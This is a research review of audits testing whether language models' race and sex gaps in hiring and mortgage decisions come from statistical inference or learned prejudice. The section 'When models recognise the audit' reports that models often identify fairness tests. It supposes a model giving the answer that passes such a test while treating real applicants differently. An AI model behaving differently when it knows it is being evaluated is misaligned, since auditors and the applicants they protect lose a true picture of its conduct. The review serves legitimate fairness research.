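Women paid too much at this lender because its model did not discriminate statistically by sex. The model based women's scores on the average risk of all borrowers with similar records, and the women among those borrowers were safer than the men. An outcome test would show the same result as prejudice against women, although the scores reflected neither dislike of women nor a belief about them.

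The finding is also an independent benchmark for language models. If a model rates a woman as slightly safer than a man with the same credit file, it may be inferring risk accurately rather than favoring women. By the same benchmark, accurate inference would not explain a model that rated Black borrowers as safer than White borrowers with the same file.

The benchmark is limited to one lender, whose files contained many details that a short prompt would omit. Coots and colleagues also had to infer borrowers' race and sex from names and other information. The returns describe only people who received loans, so if the lender had turned away some Black applicants at random and charged the rest fairly, this method would have missed the discrimination.

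Other research supports the finding about women. Bennett (2025), in *New research reveals widespread bias, inefficiency in credit scoring and mortgage lending*, reports work by Zilong Liu and Hongyan Liang on American borrowers with poor credit. Women's scores were about 6 to 8 points lower than those of men with similar credit histories, but they generally defaulted no more often than men with the same score, and sometimes less often.

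### When models recognise the audit

These tests can only explain a gap where one exists, and one large audit of recent models found almost none. *The Audit Decides the Verdict* sent 40,726 requests to five models, including Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Terra. It used 12 files each for hiring, consumer credit and emergency medicine, and attached 40 pairs of names that signalled race and sex. The models rated one applicant from 1 to 5, gave a yes-or-no decision, or ranked four applicants.

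The researchers planned 36 comparisons of Black, Hispanic and Asian applicants with White ones, and of women with men. None was statistically significant after they corrected for the number of comparisons. In hiring, the difference between Black and White applicants in yes-or-no decisions was 0.2 percentage points. The audit could detect sizeable differences: when the researchers planted a difference of 0.50 of a rank position, it measured 0.48. It couldn't distinguish planted differences of 0.10 or less from zero.

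These results don't show that models ignore race and sex. Names are a weak cue, and a file that says "woman" might have more effect. The models also ran at a temperature of 0, so each would give nearly the same yes or no every time it read the same file. With only 12 files per field, few may have been close enough to the cut-off for a small difference in the estimate to change the decision. On the finer rating scale, Black job applicants scored 0.047 points higher than White ones, but the difference was not statistically significant after the correction.

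A gap this small is hard to analyse further. Detecting that an added fact had halved the gap would take roughly 15 times as many ratings in each condition as the audit's 2,400 hiring ratings, if uncertainty shrinks with sample size in the usual way. The same applies to tests with true statistics, higher costs or invented groups, because they also require detecting a change in the gap.

Models can also identify a request as a test. When the researchers showed them one file under four different names and later asked what the request was for, the models called it a test of fairness or bias 89% of the time. They gave that answer for 2% of the rankings that disguised the comparison among different files, and for none of the single files. When the researchers instead offered a list of possible purposes, the models chose the fairness test for 70% of the disguised rankings, but also for 74% of rankings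 that contained no comparison between groups, so the list itself seems to have prompted the answer.

The models ranked all four applicants equally whenever their files were otherwise identical, even when the only difference was a hobby or neighbourhood. Equal ranks therefore show neither that a model was hiding a preference about race nor that it has none.

Recognising a test is probably most damaging when the prompts include true or reversed statistics, because those prompts draw attention to the group. A model might then give the answer it associates with passing a fairness test. Recognition could also distort the regression on the model's own estimates if the model recognises only one of the two questions as a test. Suppose it estimates a lower chance of repayment for women but recognises the decision question as part of an audit and so approves both sexes equally. The regression would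 show a bonus for women that might not exist when the model handles real applications.

Invented groups are conspicuous too, though a model may not associate them with rules about fairness. Adding ordinary facts or changing the cost of default is less likely to reveal the purpose of the test, provided the model sees one file at a time. An outcome test on real applications avoids the problem because the bank doesn't make up any cases.

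The design of a test can also create a gap by accident. Applicants gained 0.11 rank positions by appearing first in the list, about twice the largest effect of race or sex, although the researchers couldn't establish that it was really larger. When they changed the wording of their instructions, the schedule paired Black applicants' names with weaker files, which made these applicants appear to score 0.32 points lower. The difference fell to 0.01 when the researchers compared ratings of the same files. Any test that adds facts or changes costs must put every name on every file equally often in every condition.

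Letting two of the models reason before answering reduced their hiring gap from 0.075 to 0.009 points. This check was exploratory, but it suggests that researchers should use the same settings as the employer or bank whose decisions they are studying.

The table gives each explanation's predictions for a model that treats the test as an ordinary request.

| Test | Accurate inference | Inaccurate inference | Learned prejudice | What can mislead |
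|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add the fact that the group stands in for | Gap disappears | Gap disappears if the false belief concerned that fact | Gap remains | Wrong fact; approval rates near 0% or 100% |
| Compare decisions with the model's own estimates | Estimates explain the gap and match the records | Estimates explain the gap but don't match the records | Part of the gap remains unexplained | Noisy or incomplete estimates |
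| Supply true group statistics | No change | Gap moves to the accurate level | No change | Model distrusts the figures or won't use them |
| Change the cost of a wrong approval | Both groups need the same estimated chance, which moves with the cost | Same as for accurate inference | One group needs a higher estimated chance | Model ignores costs or reacts to wording |
| State reversed base rates | Gap reverses | Gap reverses | Prejudice keeps its direction | Rule against using the group |
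| Use invented groups | Gap disappears, and returns if the prompt states different rates | Same as for accurate inference | Gap disappears, and stated rates bring back only the part they justify | Names that suggest real groups; feedback from earlier decisions |
| Compare repayment by marginal borrowers | Equal | Higher in the group the model underestimates | Higher in the group it penalises | Averages used in place of marginal borrowers; missing outcomes |

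## Evidence from hiring decisions

Most recent hiring audits find that language models favour women. The simplest statistical account, in which a model learns from its training text to associate men with competence, predicts the opposite. The finding doesn't refute the broader theory of statistical discrimination, because Phelps's formula can favour either sex. A better test is how the gap changes with the candidate's file, the job and the model's training.

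### Choosing between two candidates

Wang and colleagues tested 29 models on hiring decisions in 177 occupations, which cover nearly half of American employment. For each occupation, they invented 100 candidates, drawing education, experience, grades and skills at random from realistic ranges. They made eight versions of every CV, one for each combination of gender (male or female), race (Black or White) and disability (disabled or not), and stated all three in a block of personal information near the top. The models then chose between two different candidates for the same job by answering "1" or "2". Each model made 400 such choices per occupation, or 70,800 in all.

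Because the two candidates differed in their qualifications as well as their groups, the researchers could estimate how much each attribute counted:

log odds of choosing candidate 1 = sum of [weight × (candidate 1's value − candidate 2's value)]

The 20 instruction-tuned models chose women 13% more often than otherwise identical men (a weight of 0.119), Black candidates 8% more often than White ones (0.079), and disabled candidates 6% less often than others (−0.066). This means that a woman competing with an equally qualified man would be chosen about 53 times out of 100. Being a woman counted about as much as one more year of education, but less than three more months of work experience.

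Every instruction-tuned model favoured women, and all but two favoured Black candidates. The effect of disability varied in direction from model to model.

Wang and colleagues compare the models with human employers, using a review by Lippens, Vermeiren and Baert of 169 correspondence experiments. Employers responded positively to women 4% more often than to men, to Black applicants 32% less often than to White ones, and to disabled applicants 41% less often than to others. A model that learned to imitate these employers would be unlikely to favour men, but it would heavily penalise Black candidates. The models' preference for Black candidates is therefore harder to explain as imitation than their preference for women. The sizes of the human and model gaps are less comparable than their directions, because an employer can call back both applicants or neither, while the models had to choose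 one.

### Skills and missing experience

Wang and colleagues argue that the models behave much like human employers who discriminate statistically. Part of their evidence is that the same increase in skills helped some groups more than others. An increase of one standard deviation in general skills added 0.19 to the log odds for a White man without a disability. It added a further 0.13 for women, 0.12 for Black candidates and 0.14 for disabled candidates. By these estimates, women's advantage roughly doubles among candidates whose skills are one standard deviation above average and disappears among those one standard deviation below.

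In Phelps's model, a steeper line means that the signal is more reliable for that group. Aigner and Cain expected signals to be less reliable for disadvantaged groups, and Blattner and Nelson found this in credit scores. Another possible inference is that someone who reached the same level of skill despite more obstacles must be more able. An employer who reasoned this way should also be more impressed by a woman's grades, but the models gave those no clear extra weight.

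Hoffmann, Jouffroy and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating LLM Behavior in Hiring*, also tested how a model weighs signals from different groups. They asked Gemini 2.0 Flash to score 10,800 invented profiles of freelance software developers against 16 projects, in French. First names suggested a European man, a European woman or an Arab man. On average, the names changed scores by no more than 0.002 points on a ten-point scale.

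The average concealed small differences in opposite directions. When the profile matched the project perfectly, men with Arabic names scored 0.026 points lower than men with European names. When the profile showed too little experience, they scored about 0.045 points higher, because the language model penalised their inexperience less. Phelps's theory predicts this reversal if experience is a less reliable signal for the group. But the language model penalised Arabic-named men more for having no track record on the freelance platform, as if that signal were more reliable for them. The theory can accommodate both results only with a separate assumption for each signal. The differences were also tiny compared with the penalty for inexperience, about 2.25 points.

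Wang and colleagues' other evidence comes from candidates who had never worked. These candidates' CVs had no work section, where the other CVs also described general skills. According to Phelps, a decision-maker with less information should rely more on the group average. The table shows the weights in the instruction-tuned models.

| Group | With work experience | Without work experience |
|---|---|---|
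| Women, compared with men | +0.136 | +0.096 |
| Black candidates, compared with White | +0.094 | +0.075 |
| Disabled candidates, compared with others | −0.072 | −0.121 |

All three groups did worse without a work section, though the change for Black candidates was too small to distinguish from chance. Phelps would predict the result for disabled candidates if the models started from a lower estimate of their ability.

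The result for women is harder to explain. If the models estimated that women were more productive, women's lead should have grown when the CV contained less information. If they estimated that women were less productive, inference alone would have put women behind men in both columns. The theory can fit the figures only if the models also give women a separate bonus. For example, they might add 0.16 for being a woman, while a lower estimate of productivity subtracts 0.02 for women with experience and 0.06 for those without. But the figures would also fit a model that makes no inference about women's productivity and gives a smaller bonus to women without experience.

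The test is also flawed because a missing work section revealed that the candidate had no experience. Its absence reduced a candidate's odds by about 97%. A better test would hide the work history of candidates who have one.

### What post-training changes

Wang and colleagues compared ten pairs of base and instruction-tuned models and found that post-training increased the advantage of women by 396%, the advantage of Black candidates by 413%, and the penalty for disabled candidates by 152%.

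Post-training also amplified nearly everything else. The base models had hardly responded to qualifications, and post-training made the weights on qualifications 3.4 to 4.5 times as large. The middle column below shows what would have happened if post-training had simply multiplied every weight by four.

| Attribute | Base models | Base models × 4 | Instruction-tuned models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Woman | 0.026 | 0.10 | 0.13 |
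| Black | 0.019 | 0.07 | 0.10 |
| Disabled | −0.035 | −0.14 | −0.09 |
| One more year of education | 0.021 | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| One more year of experience | 0.094 | 0.38 | 0.40 |
| Grades one standard deviation higher | 0.142 | 0.57 | 0.50 |

The advantages of women and Black candidates grew about fivefold, but the weights on qualifications grew almost as much, so the importance of gender relative to qualifications changed much less. In these ten pairs, being a woman counted as much as 1.2 years of education before post-training and 1.3 years afterwards. The base models' weights are too imprecise to show that the advantages really grew more than the weights on qualifications. Relative to education, the disability penalty shrank from the equivalent of 1.6 years to 0.9.

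But a general increase in responsiveness can't explain how women's advantage varied between jobs. In the base models, for jobs of average pay and size, the advantage was close to zero in the occupations with the fewest women and about 0.05 in those with the most, as we would expect if the models had learned which jobs women do. If post-training had multiplied these weights by four, the difference between the two kinds of occupation would have grown to about 0.2. Instead it stayed at about 0.04, while women's advantage rose by roughly 0.1 in both.

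Post-training therefore seems to have added a fairly uniform bonus for women to an existing occupational pattern. Women's advantage shrank when the work history was missing. A belief that women are better at every job could also produce a uniform advantage, but that advantage should have grown without the work history.

Gadhia, Hoyle and Stańczak (2026), in *Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle*, found a similar shift when they asked a small Olmo 3 model to write stories about workers in 15 occupations without specifying the workers' sex. They tested the model after each stage of post-training. The odds that the worker was a woman were 2.3 times the base model's after training on example answers, 2.8 times after training on preferred answers, and 3.1 times after training on tasks with checkable solutions. Carpenters and mechanics remained the least likely to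 be women.

The increase doesn't simply reflect how often women appeared in the example answers, which contained only 7.7% more female than male words and mostly associated the 15 occupations with men. The base model had already made more workers female than American labour statistics would imply, so the tilt towards women began before post-training. Writing about a female engineer isn't the same as preferring to hire one, but the stories show the same combination of a general shift towards women and a persistent ranking of jobs.

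Wang and colleagues looked for the cause of the difference between groups in the same collection of example answers. Of its 110,295 safety-related examples, 5.8% mentioned gender, 5.1% race and 4.6% disability. The shortfall for disability was larger among examples that advocated equality for a group, where disability appeared 34% less often than gender and 40% less often than race. This may help to explain why disabled candidates gained no advantage. But it doesn't explain why women gained more than Black candidates across the ten pairs, since the examples advocated equality for racial groups more often than for women. To show that the examples caused the difference between groups, researchers would have to change them and retrain the model.

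The researchers also took measurements inside some of the models, which process text in a series of steps called layers. They changed only one candidate's group and measured how far this moved each layer's activity towards choosing that candidate. In the larger Olmo 3 model, post-training shifted this effect at the final layer by +0.27 for women, +0.44 for Black candidates and −0.08 for disabled candidates. These figures measure movement towards choosing a candidate, not the model's estimate of ability, so they would be the same whether the word "female" raised that estimate or added a bonus to the candidate's score.

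### Occupations, countries and generations of models

If a model's preference comes from inference about men and women in a particular job, the gap should vary between jobs. Chaturvedi and Chaturvedi (2025), in *Who Gets the Callback?*, tested this with 332,044 advertisements from an Indian government job portal. They told six open models, each with 7 to 9 billion parameters, that "Mr. X" and "Ms. X" were equally qualified, and asked which should get an interview. The prompts included no CVs. Women received 1.4% of the callbacks from Ministral, 41% from Llama 3.1 and 87.3% from Gemma.

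To compare occupations fairly, the researchers adjusted each model's threshold so that women received half of its callbacks overall. Women still received fewer callbacks in male-dominated fields such as construction and more in fields such as personal care. Depending on the model, 21% to 38% of the women would have had to switch occupations to match the men's distribution. In most models, the jobs for which women were chosen also paid about 9% to 57% less, but with Llama 3 they paid about 16% more.

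The occupational pattern fits inference from base rates, but the inference would be poor. The small share of women among builders doesn't show that a qualified woman would be a worse builder. The figures of 1.4% and 87.3% also can't both reflect accurate beliefs about the same jobs, although a forced choice can exaggerate small differences in belief. Instructions about personality, which contained no information about the candidates, changed the results too. When the researchers told Llama 3.1 to act like a disagreeable person, women's share of callbacks fell to 11%, and when they told it to be very open to experience, the share rose above 95%.

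Cruz, Moreno-Okuno and Zamilpa (2026), in *Gender Bias in Automated CV Evaluation*, tested for "stereotype-based statistical discrimination", which they expected to favour women in jobs associated with women and men in jobs associated with men. GPT-4o scored 2,350 invented Mexican CVs from 1 to 10 for each of six jobs, then scored them again with the candidate's first name and stated sex switched. The table averages the effect of switching from female to male and from male to female.

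| Job | Women's lead, in points |
|---|---|
| Primary school teacher | 0.27 |
| Nurse | 0.25 |
| Cleaning supervisor | 0.14 |
| Chief financial officer | 0.09 |
| Software developer | 0.08 |
| Truck driver | −0.04 |

The order of the jobs supports the hypothesis, but the direction of the gender gaps supports it only partly. A stereotype alone should have put women behind men for finance chief and developer jobs, but the study's figures show them ahead, even though its introduction reports that they were behind for developers. The results look like an occupational stereotype combined with a general bonus for women, the same pattern as in Wang and colleagues' instruction-tuned models. Cruz and colleagues suggest that the model may be adjusting for fairness, but their experiment can't identify the cause. Small leads can still change a shortlist. Women made up about 60% of the top-scoring 2%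 of candidates for finance chief.

Japan is a different test of base rates because women hold only about 11% of management posts there. Hoffstedde, Hirota and colleagues (2026), in *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions*, gave five models 60 CVs in Japanese with 12 male and 12 female names. CVs with female names scored 0.162 points higher on a ten-point scale. The gap was similar for finance managers, doctors, nurses and secretaries, so unlike in Mexico, it didn't follow the share of women in each job. Telling the models to disregard the candidate's name and gender made no clear difference.

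This is evidence against inference from Japanese base rates, but the CVs described American careers that Claude Sonnet 4.6 had converted into the Japanese format. The researchers also didn't run the same CVs through an American version of the test, so they couldn't measure how much the country mattered.

The gaps differ between older and newer models, which is another reason to doubt that they reflect accurate beliefs. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* attached distinctively Black and White names to otherwise identical candidates for 6,007 American jobs. GPT-3.5-turbo, from 2023, favoured White names by 2.12 percentage points and male names by 1.92. No model released since 2024 significantly favoured White or male names. Many favoured Black names, by up to 3.01 points, or female names, by up to 5.80 points. GPT-5.4-mini, from March 2026, had no clear gap by race or gender.

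The productivity of American workers can't have reversed so quickly, so at least some of these models can't have been making accurate inferences. A change in post-training is a plausible cause, but developers may have changed the pretraining text too. The comparison over time also depends on a single model from 2023, and *JobFair* found that GPT-3.5 favoured women when the CV stated the candidate's sex.

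### What the employer seems to want

A model may also be predicting whom the employer would choose. About 2% of the Indian job advertisements stated a preference for men or women, and the models mostly followed it, with agreement of between 55% and 92% after correcting for chance.

Subtler differences in wording can also have an effect. In *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs*, Kitahara and Yamaguchi (2026) asked six small models to rate, from 1 to 10, how strongly they would recommend jobs to candidates. Half of the 40 advertisements used words such as "competitive" and "decisive", and half used words such as "collaborative" and "supportive". Women averaged 6.72 for the competitive jobs and 7.53 for the collaborative ones, while men averaged 6.85 and 7.11. Women therefore scored 0.13 points below men for the competitive jobs and 0.42 points above them for the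 collaborative ones. The two sets of advertisements also had different job titles, but women's scores still changed more than men's between the sets when the researchers removed the titles.

For race, Kitahara and Yamaguchi used pairs of advertisements with the same title. One version promised equal opportunity, while the other asked for qualities such as "seamless cultural fit". Black candidates scored 1.29 points higher than White candidates with the equal-opportunity version, but only 0.09 points higher with the other. The wording also affected White candidates' scores, but less.

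Neither advertisement contained information about how productive Black and White workers are. The model seems to have responded to what the employer appeared to want, so its answer may reproduce an employer's taste even if the model has no fixed preference. It could also have inferred that Black workers would be unhappy at the second company, since the task was to judge how well the job suited the candidate. That would be statistical discrimination about job satisfaction rather than productivity.

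Details about the employer also affected larger models. *JobFair* and many other audits use short, generic prompts. *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (2025) added company names, descriptions of company culture from public careers pages, and limits such as accepting only the top 10% of candidates. Interview rates then differed by up to 12% in models including GPT-4o and Claude 4 Sonnet, always in favour of Black and female candidates. The careers pages may have suggested that the company wanted a diverse workforce. The hiring limit may have exposed an existing preference by moving the cut-off to a level where a small difference in score could change the decision.

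The same study identified the patterns of internal activity that represented race and gender and neutralised them. This greatly reduced the gaps, typically to less than 1%, with little loss of performance on other tasks. The result confirms that the models' representations of race and gender caused the gaps, but it can't show whether they did so through statistical inference or prejudice, since both depend on those representations.

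### Merit ratings and hiring decisions

In *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models*, Gerszberg, Hamori and Lo (2026) collected merit ratings as well as hiring decisions, though from older models such as Llama 2, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. They attached different names and pronouns to 120 real CVs. In separate requests, they asked the models to rate the candidate's qualifications from 1 to 10, decide whether to hire the candidate, and suggest a salary.

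The models generally rated women as more qualified than men and were 14.46% more likely to hire them. Some of women's advantage may therefore come from a higher estimate of their merit. The study didn't test how much of the hiring gap the ratings explain, so it's unclear whether the models also favored women over equally rated men. The ratings themselves may also partly reflect a preference for women.

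Most of the models nevertheless offered women slightly lower salaries, which a higher estimate of women's merit can't explain. The models may have been predicting what companies usually pay women, in which case they drew on different patterns in the training text for hiring and for salaries.

To learn whether a model's ratings are accurate, researchers need to know which candidate is better. In *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening*, Castleman, Shen and colleagues (2026) built pairs of CVs from 186 real job descriptions by adding or removing relevant qualifications, so that one candidate had all of the other's qualifications and more. Claude Sonnet 4 chose the better candidate 96% of the time, and larger and newer models generally did better than smaller and older ones. This check is useful before interpreting a gap between groups, because if a model can't recognise the better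 CV, its estimates of merit are too unreliable to compare with its decisions.

Castleman and colleagues also gave the models pairs of equally qualified candidates and allowed them to choose neither. The models often chose one anyway, and some favoured Black and female candidates in some occupations, such as software engineering. The researchers treat any such preference as an error. An employer in Phelps's model would not, because two people with equal CVs may still differ in ways the CVs don't show, and group membership might help predict those differences. Only records of job performance could show whether it does, and none of these hiring experiments has them.

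## Evidence from loan decisions

Lenders' records show who repaid their loans, which allows a test that was not possible in the hiring experiments. So far, researchers have used these records to help judge one race gap. In 2024, several leading models treated Black mortgage applicants worse than White applicants with the same file. Models from 2025 more often favour minority applicants and women.

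### Real applications with a different race

*Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in LLMs* (Bowen, Stein and colleagues, 2024) used 1,000 mortgage applications that American lenders reported to the government for 2022. The researchers added credit scores, which the public records leave out, and made six versions of each application by combining a label of Black or White with a score of 640, 715 or 790. They then used GPT-4 Turbo, an OpenAI model, to approve or reject each version and set an interest rate between 3% and 10%.

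In the August 2025 version of the study, the model approved about 96% of applications labeled White and 87% of the same applications labeled Black, a gap of 8.5 percentage points. It also set interest rates 0.35 percentage points higher for Black applicants. Labeling an applicant Black had the same effect on approval as lowering their credit score by 120 points, and the same effect on the interest rate as lowering it by about 30 points.

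Most of the gap between Black and White applicants was a penalty for Black applicants. Compared with its approval rate for files that stated no race, the model's rate was 7.7 points lower for Black applicants, 1.2 points lower for Hispanic applicants and 0.8 points higher for White applicants.

The gap was widest for weak files. The table shows what the study's regressions imply at each credit score.

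| Credit score | White lead in approvals | Extra interest for Black applicants |
|---|---|---|
| 640 | 14 points | 0.49 points |
| 715 | 8.5 points | 0.35 points |
| 790 | 3 points | 0.21 points |

The gap was also larger for applicants with more debt relative to their income, and for loans that were larger relative to the value of the house.

This pattern doesn't favour either theory. The model approved almost all strong applicants of both races, so any gap between them had to be small. When Bowen and colleagues reran the analysis in log odds, the penalty hardly varied with debts or loan size, and its link with credit scores was clear in only one of two regressions. A constant penalty could therefore explain the approvals.

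The interest rates are ambiguous too. If a lender believes that Black borrowers' odds of default are one and a half times those of White borrowers with the same file, he would raise a default risk of 2% to about 3%, but a risk of 10% to about 14%, so he would add more to the rates of risky Black borrowers. Unequal reliability of credit scores is a less likely cause. The model's rates varied more with the score when the applicant was Black, which would make sense if scores were more reliable for Black borrowers, but Blattner and Nelson found that they are noisier for minorities.

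Bowen and colleagues ran the same test on seven other models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. All eight models set higher interest rates for Black applicants, by between 0.07 and 0.47 percentage points. Five also approved them less often, with gaps from 1 to 32 percentage points. GPT-4 and the larger Llama 3 model had no clear gap in approvals, and the smaller Llama 3 approved everyone. Claude 3 Opus gave a usable answer for only 74% of the versions with a Black applicant, even after up to ten tries per prompt, compared with nearly all of those with a White applicant.

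All of these models are now old, and the gap could also change within months. When the researchers repeated the main experiment in July 2024, three months after the first run, GPT-4 Turbo's approval gap had grown to 13.5 points.

Real lenders see names and addresses even when they aren't told an applicant's race. In further tests on GPT-4 Turbo, distinctively Black names lowered approvals by 1.3 points and raised interest rates by 0.10 points. Placing the applicant in the city with the state's largest share of Black residents, instead of the smallest, raised rates by 0.06 points and had no clear effect on approvals.

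### Whether repayment justified the higher rates

A model that accurately imitated today's lenders would not produce an approval gap of 8.5 points. Bhutta, Hizmo and Ringo (2025) used confidential data on American mortgage applications in *How Much Does Racial Bias Affect Mortgage Lending?* and found that applicants' risk explained most of the racial difference in refusals. Only 1 to 2 percentage points remained, and risk factors missing from their data explained at least part of that. But the training text also describes earlier decades of lending, and a model could have learned to imitate lenders from those decades.

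Bowen and colleagues compared the model's rates with actual repayment by matching 1,000 approved loans to records from Freddie Mac, a government-sponsored company that buys mortgages. The records include real credit scores and show which borrowers had fallen behind on payments by late 2024. GPT-4 Turbo set similar rates for Black and White borrowers with the same credit score, debts and loan-to-value ratio when the prompt left out race. Once the prompt stated each borrower's true race, the model set rates 0.43 percentage points higher for Black borrowers.

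After adjustment for the same risk factors, Black borrowers' rate of late payment was 2.5 percentage points lower, with a margin of error of about 8 points either way, so there is no clear evidence that they fell behind more often. Bowen and colleagues conclude that the surcharge doesn't fit profit-maximising behaviour and may partly reflect dislike, which they call animus.

The surcharge was too high if it implies more extra risk than Black borrowers posed. The model would have charged a White borrower the same 0.43 points more if his credit score had been almost one standard deviation lower. Borrowers with scores that much lower fell behind on payments about 6.5 percentage points more often. At the upper end of the margin of error, Black borrowers fell behind about 6 percentage points more often than comparable White borrowers. The surcharge was therefore slightly larger than the data can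 support, which counts, though only narrowly, against the explanation that the model inferred risk accurately.

The test has other weaknesses. The study's averages imply that only about 55 of the 1,000 borrowers were Black. Real lenders had already approved all 1,000 borrowers, and if those lenders were stricter with Black applicants, the Black borrowers in the sample would be unusually safe. The researchers also didn't ask GPT-4 Turbo how likely each borrower was to repay, so the results can't separate a false belief about repayment from learned prejudice.

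### What an instruction to be unbiased changes

Bowen and colleagues then repeated the first experiment with the words "You should use no bias in making this decision" before each question. The approval gap disappeared because the model approved more Black applicants, while approvals of White applicants hardly changed. The gap in interest rates fell by about 60%, from 0.35 to 0.14 points.

An instruction to comply with fair-lending law was less effective. It removed about 70% of the approval gap and 30% of the interest-rate gap. It also made the model stricter overall, lowering White applicants' approvals by 4 points and raising their interest rates by 0.18 points. The researchers tried both instructions only on GPT-4 Turbo.

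The words "use no bias" contain no information about who repays, so they give a rational lender no reason to revise his estimates. But a language model's estimate of Black borrowers' risk may still change, because changing a prompt can change which patterns from its training the model draws on.

Alternatively, the model may keep a low estimate but stop using it. American law similarly requires a lender who knows that two groups repay at different rates not to use that knowledge.

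The penalty may also never have depended on an estimate of repayment. The clerk in the earlier example thought members of group B were as likely to repay as anyone else, but he refused them because he had learned to predict a prejudiced officer's decisions. If the bank asked him to predict a fair officer instead, he would stop refusing them without changing his estimate of their repayment. An instruction to be unbiased could stop a model from copying prejudiced decisions in the same way.

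Researchers could distinguish these possibilities by asking for each applicant's chance of repaying, both with and without the instruction.

| What the instruction does | Estimates for Black and White applicants without it | Estimates with it |
|---|---|---|
| Changes a belief | Different | Equal |
| Stops the model from using a belief | Different | Still different |
| Switches off a copied habit | Equal | Equal |

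No one has reported this test for the mortgage experiment, but the existing results make it less likely that the instruction simply changed the model's belief about risk. If a single belief had caused both gaps, weakening it should have reduced both by similar proportions. The instruction cut the interest gap by 60%. The same cut to the approval penalty, measured in log odds, would have left an approval gap of about two percentage points, but no gap remained. The instruction could more easily have affected the two answers unequally if the model treated it as a rule against using race or as a cue to imitate a different lender.

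GPT-4 Turbo stopped refusing Black applicants at a higher rate without being given any new information about repayment, whereas the Chilean loan officers kept discriminating even after they learned that women repay more reliably. The model's penalty therefore depended on how the task was phrased. This doesn't show whether the gap came from inference or prejudice, because an instruction could suppress the effect of either.

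### Following race through a model's layers

Cook and Kazinnik (2025), in *Social Group Bias in AI Finance*, doubt that such instructions are enough. They studied five models that anyone can download and run, which allowed them to record the models' internal activity. They simulated 197 mortgage applicants with realistic finances and submitted each one as Black and as White. One version of the test included only the applicant's race and credit score, while the other added details such as income, debts and loan size. The table shows how much more interest the models charged Black applicants.

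| Model | Credit score only | Fuller file |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.59 points | 0.05 points |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.13 points | 0.32 points |
| Mistral v0.3 | 0.20 points | 0.14 points |
| Command R | −0.97 points | 0.23 points |
| Command R+ | 0.10 points | 0.16 points |

The gap narrowed overall when the models had a fuller file, which Cook and Kazinnik describe as consistent with statistical discrimination. But the gap grew in two of the models, and in Command R a large discount for Black applicants became a surcharge. The two prompts also differed in wording, so the extra facts may not have caused all of the change.

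Mistral's answers are hard to explain by any single belief about risk. When given only a poor credit score, it set higher interest rates for Black applicants than for White ones, but it was also more confident about approving the Black applicants. A lender who thought Black applicants were riskier would charge them more and approve fewer of them.

The researchers also told Mistral the race of the loan officer it was playing. With only the credit score to go on, it charged Black applicants 0.31 points more than White applicants when it played a White officer, and 0.37 points less when it played a Black officer. When it played a Latino officer, it charged the two groups nearly the same. The officer's race does not help predict whether an applicant with a given file will repay, so these changes look more like imitation of different loan officers than inference about borrowers.

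This is some of the best evidence for a copied habit in lending, but it is limited. With fuller files, Mistral's surcharge ranged only from 0.07 points when it played a Black officer to 0.14 when it played a White one, and Command R didn't follow the same pattern. Cook and Kazinnik see a substantial role for taste-based discrimination, but acknowledge that they can't cleanly separate it from inference. They also argue that the models systematically disadvantage one group, which is weaker support because Phelps's lender does so too.

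To find where the models represented race, the researchers gave them pairs of sentences that differed only in the words "Black" and "white". They recorded the activity in every layer, subtracted one sentence's activity from the other's, and used a statistical method to extract the main pattern in the differences. In Mistral, which has 32 layers, this pattern appeared mostly in the last few layers when the question was about approval. When the question was about interest rates, it also appeared in early layers.

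The pattern also shifted with proxies for race, moving in opposite directions for the names of Howard University, a historically Black institution, and Brigham Young University, where fewer than 1% of students are Black. Replacing race with these universities still produced gaps in interest rates, but the gaps were usually smaller. The comparison isn't purely racial, because almost all of Brigham Young's students are members of the Mormon church.

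Cook and Kazinnik then adjusted the model's activity while it processed an application, by adding or subtracting a scaled copy of the race pattern. This adjustment, called a control vector, reduced the average size of the differences in interest rates by 33% across models and prompts. The largest reduction was about 70%, in Mistral with fuller files, where the average difference fell from 0.14 to 0.04 points. In Llama 3.1 8B with the same files, the adjustment had almost no effect.

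These reductions may be somewhat overstated. For each model and prompt, the researchers chose the adjustment strength that made the gap smallest, then measured success by the same gap on the same applicants. A bank would need to test the adjustment on new applications and check that it didn't make the model worse at judging risk.

Cook and Kazinnik worry that an instruction in the prompt may hide bias without removing it. Their results don't contradict those of Bowen and colleagues, because the two studies measured different things. Bowen and colleagues found that approvals became equal when they told OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo to "use no bias", but they couldn't examine the model's internal workings. Cook and Kazinnik did this with other models and found that race affected many layers, but they report no test of an instruction. We therefore don't know whether "use no bias" would work on Mistral,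 or what it changed inside GPT-4 Turbo.

The control vector may also hide bias. It doesn't change the model's parameters, so the gap returns when the bank switches the vector off, just as it returns when somebody deletes the instruction. An internal adjustment is harder for a user to remove by accident, but it doesn't necessarily correct more of the underlying bias.

### Equal approvals and unequal activity

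A model can treat applicants equally and still represent their race. *Fair outputs, Biased Internals* (Tripathy and Buckmann, 2026) demonstrated this in Gemma 3 12B, a Google model that anyone can download, using 1,500 pairs of invented mortgage applications. The applications in each pair differed only in whether the applicant's name was typically Black or White. The model approved 27.27% of the applications with White names and 27.13% of those with Black names. Only 22 pairs received different decisions, 12 favouring the White name and 10 the Black one. The model was equally confident in its decisions about both groups.

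The average difference in the model's activity between the two groups grew from layer to layer, then almost vanished in the last one. It was only about 1% as large as the rest of the activity in the layers where the researchers measured this.

To test whether this difference could affect a decision, Tripathy and Buckmann took 32 applications with White names that the model had approved and added a multiple of the average difference between Black and White names to the activity in one layer at a time. Adding 40 times the difference in the middle layers turned almost all of the approvals into refusals, but adding it in late layers had little effect. When they took the difference from a late layer and added it in a middle one, ten times its strength was enough to reverse every approval.

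Pushing applications with Black names towards the White average changed far fewer decisions than the reverse. By contrast, in Qwen 2.5 14B, a model from Alibaba, pushing mostly changed decisions for applications with Black names. In Llama 3.1 8B, pushing didn't reliably change decisions, because strong pushes made the model's answers incoherent.

As a control, they repeated the test with the average difference between names of the same race. This difference was much smaller and reversed far fewer approvals, which suggests that race mattered and not just any change of name. However, multiplying a smaller difference by the same number also gives a weaker push, so a stricter control would make the pushes equally strong.

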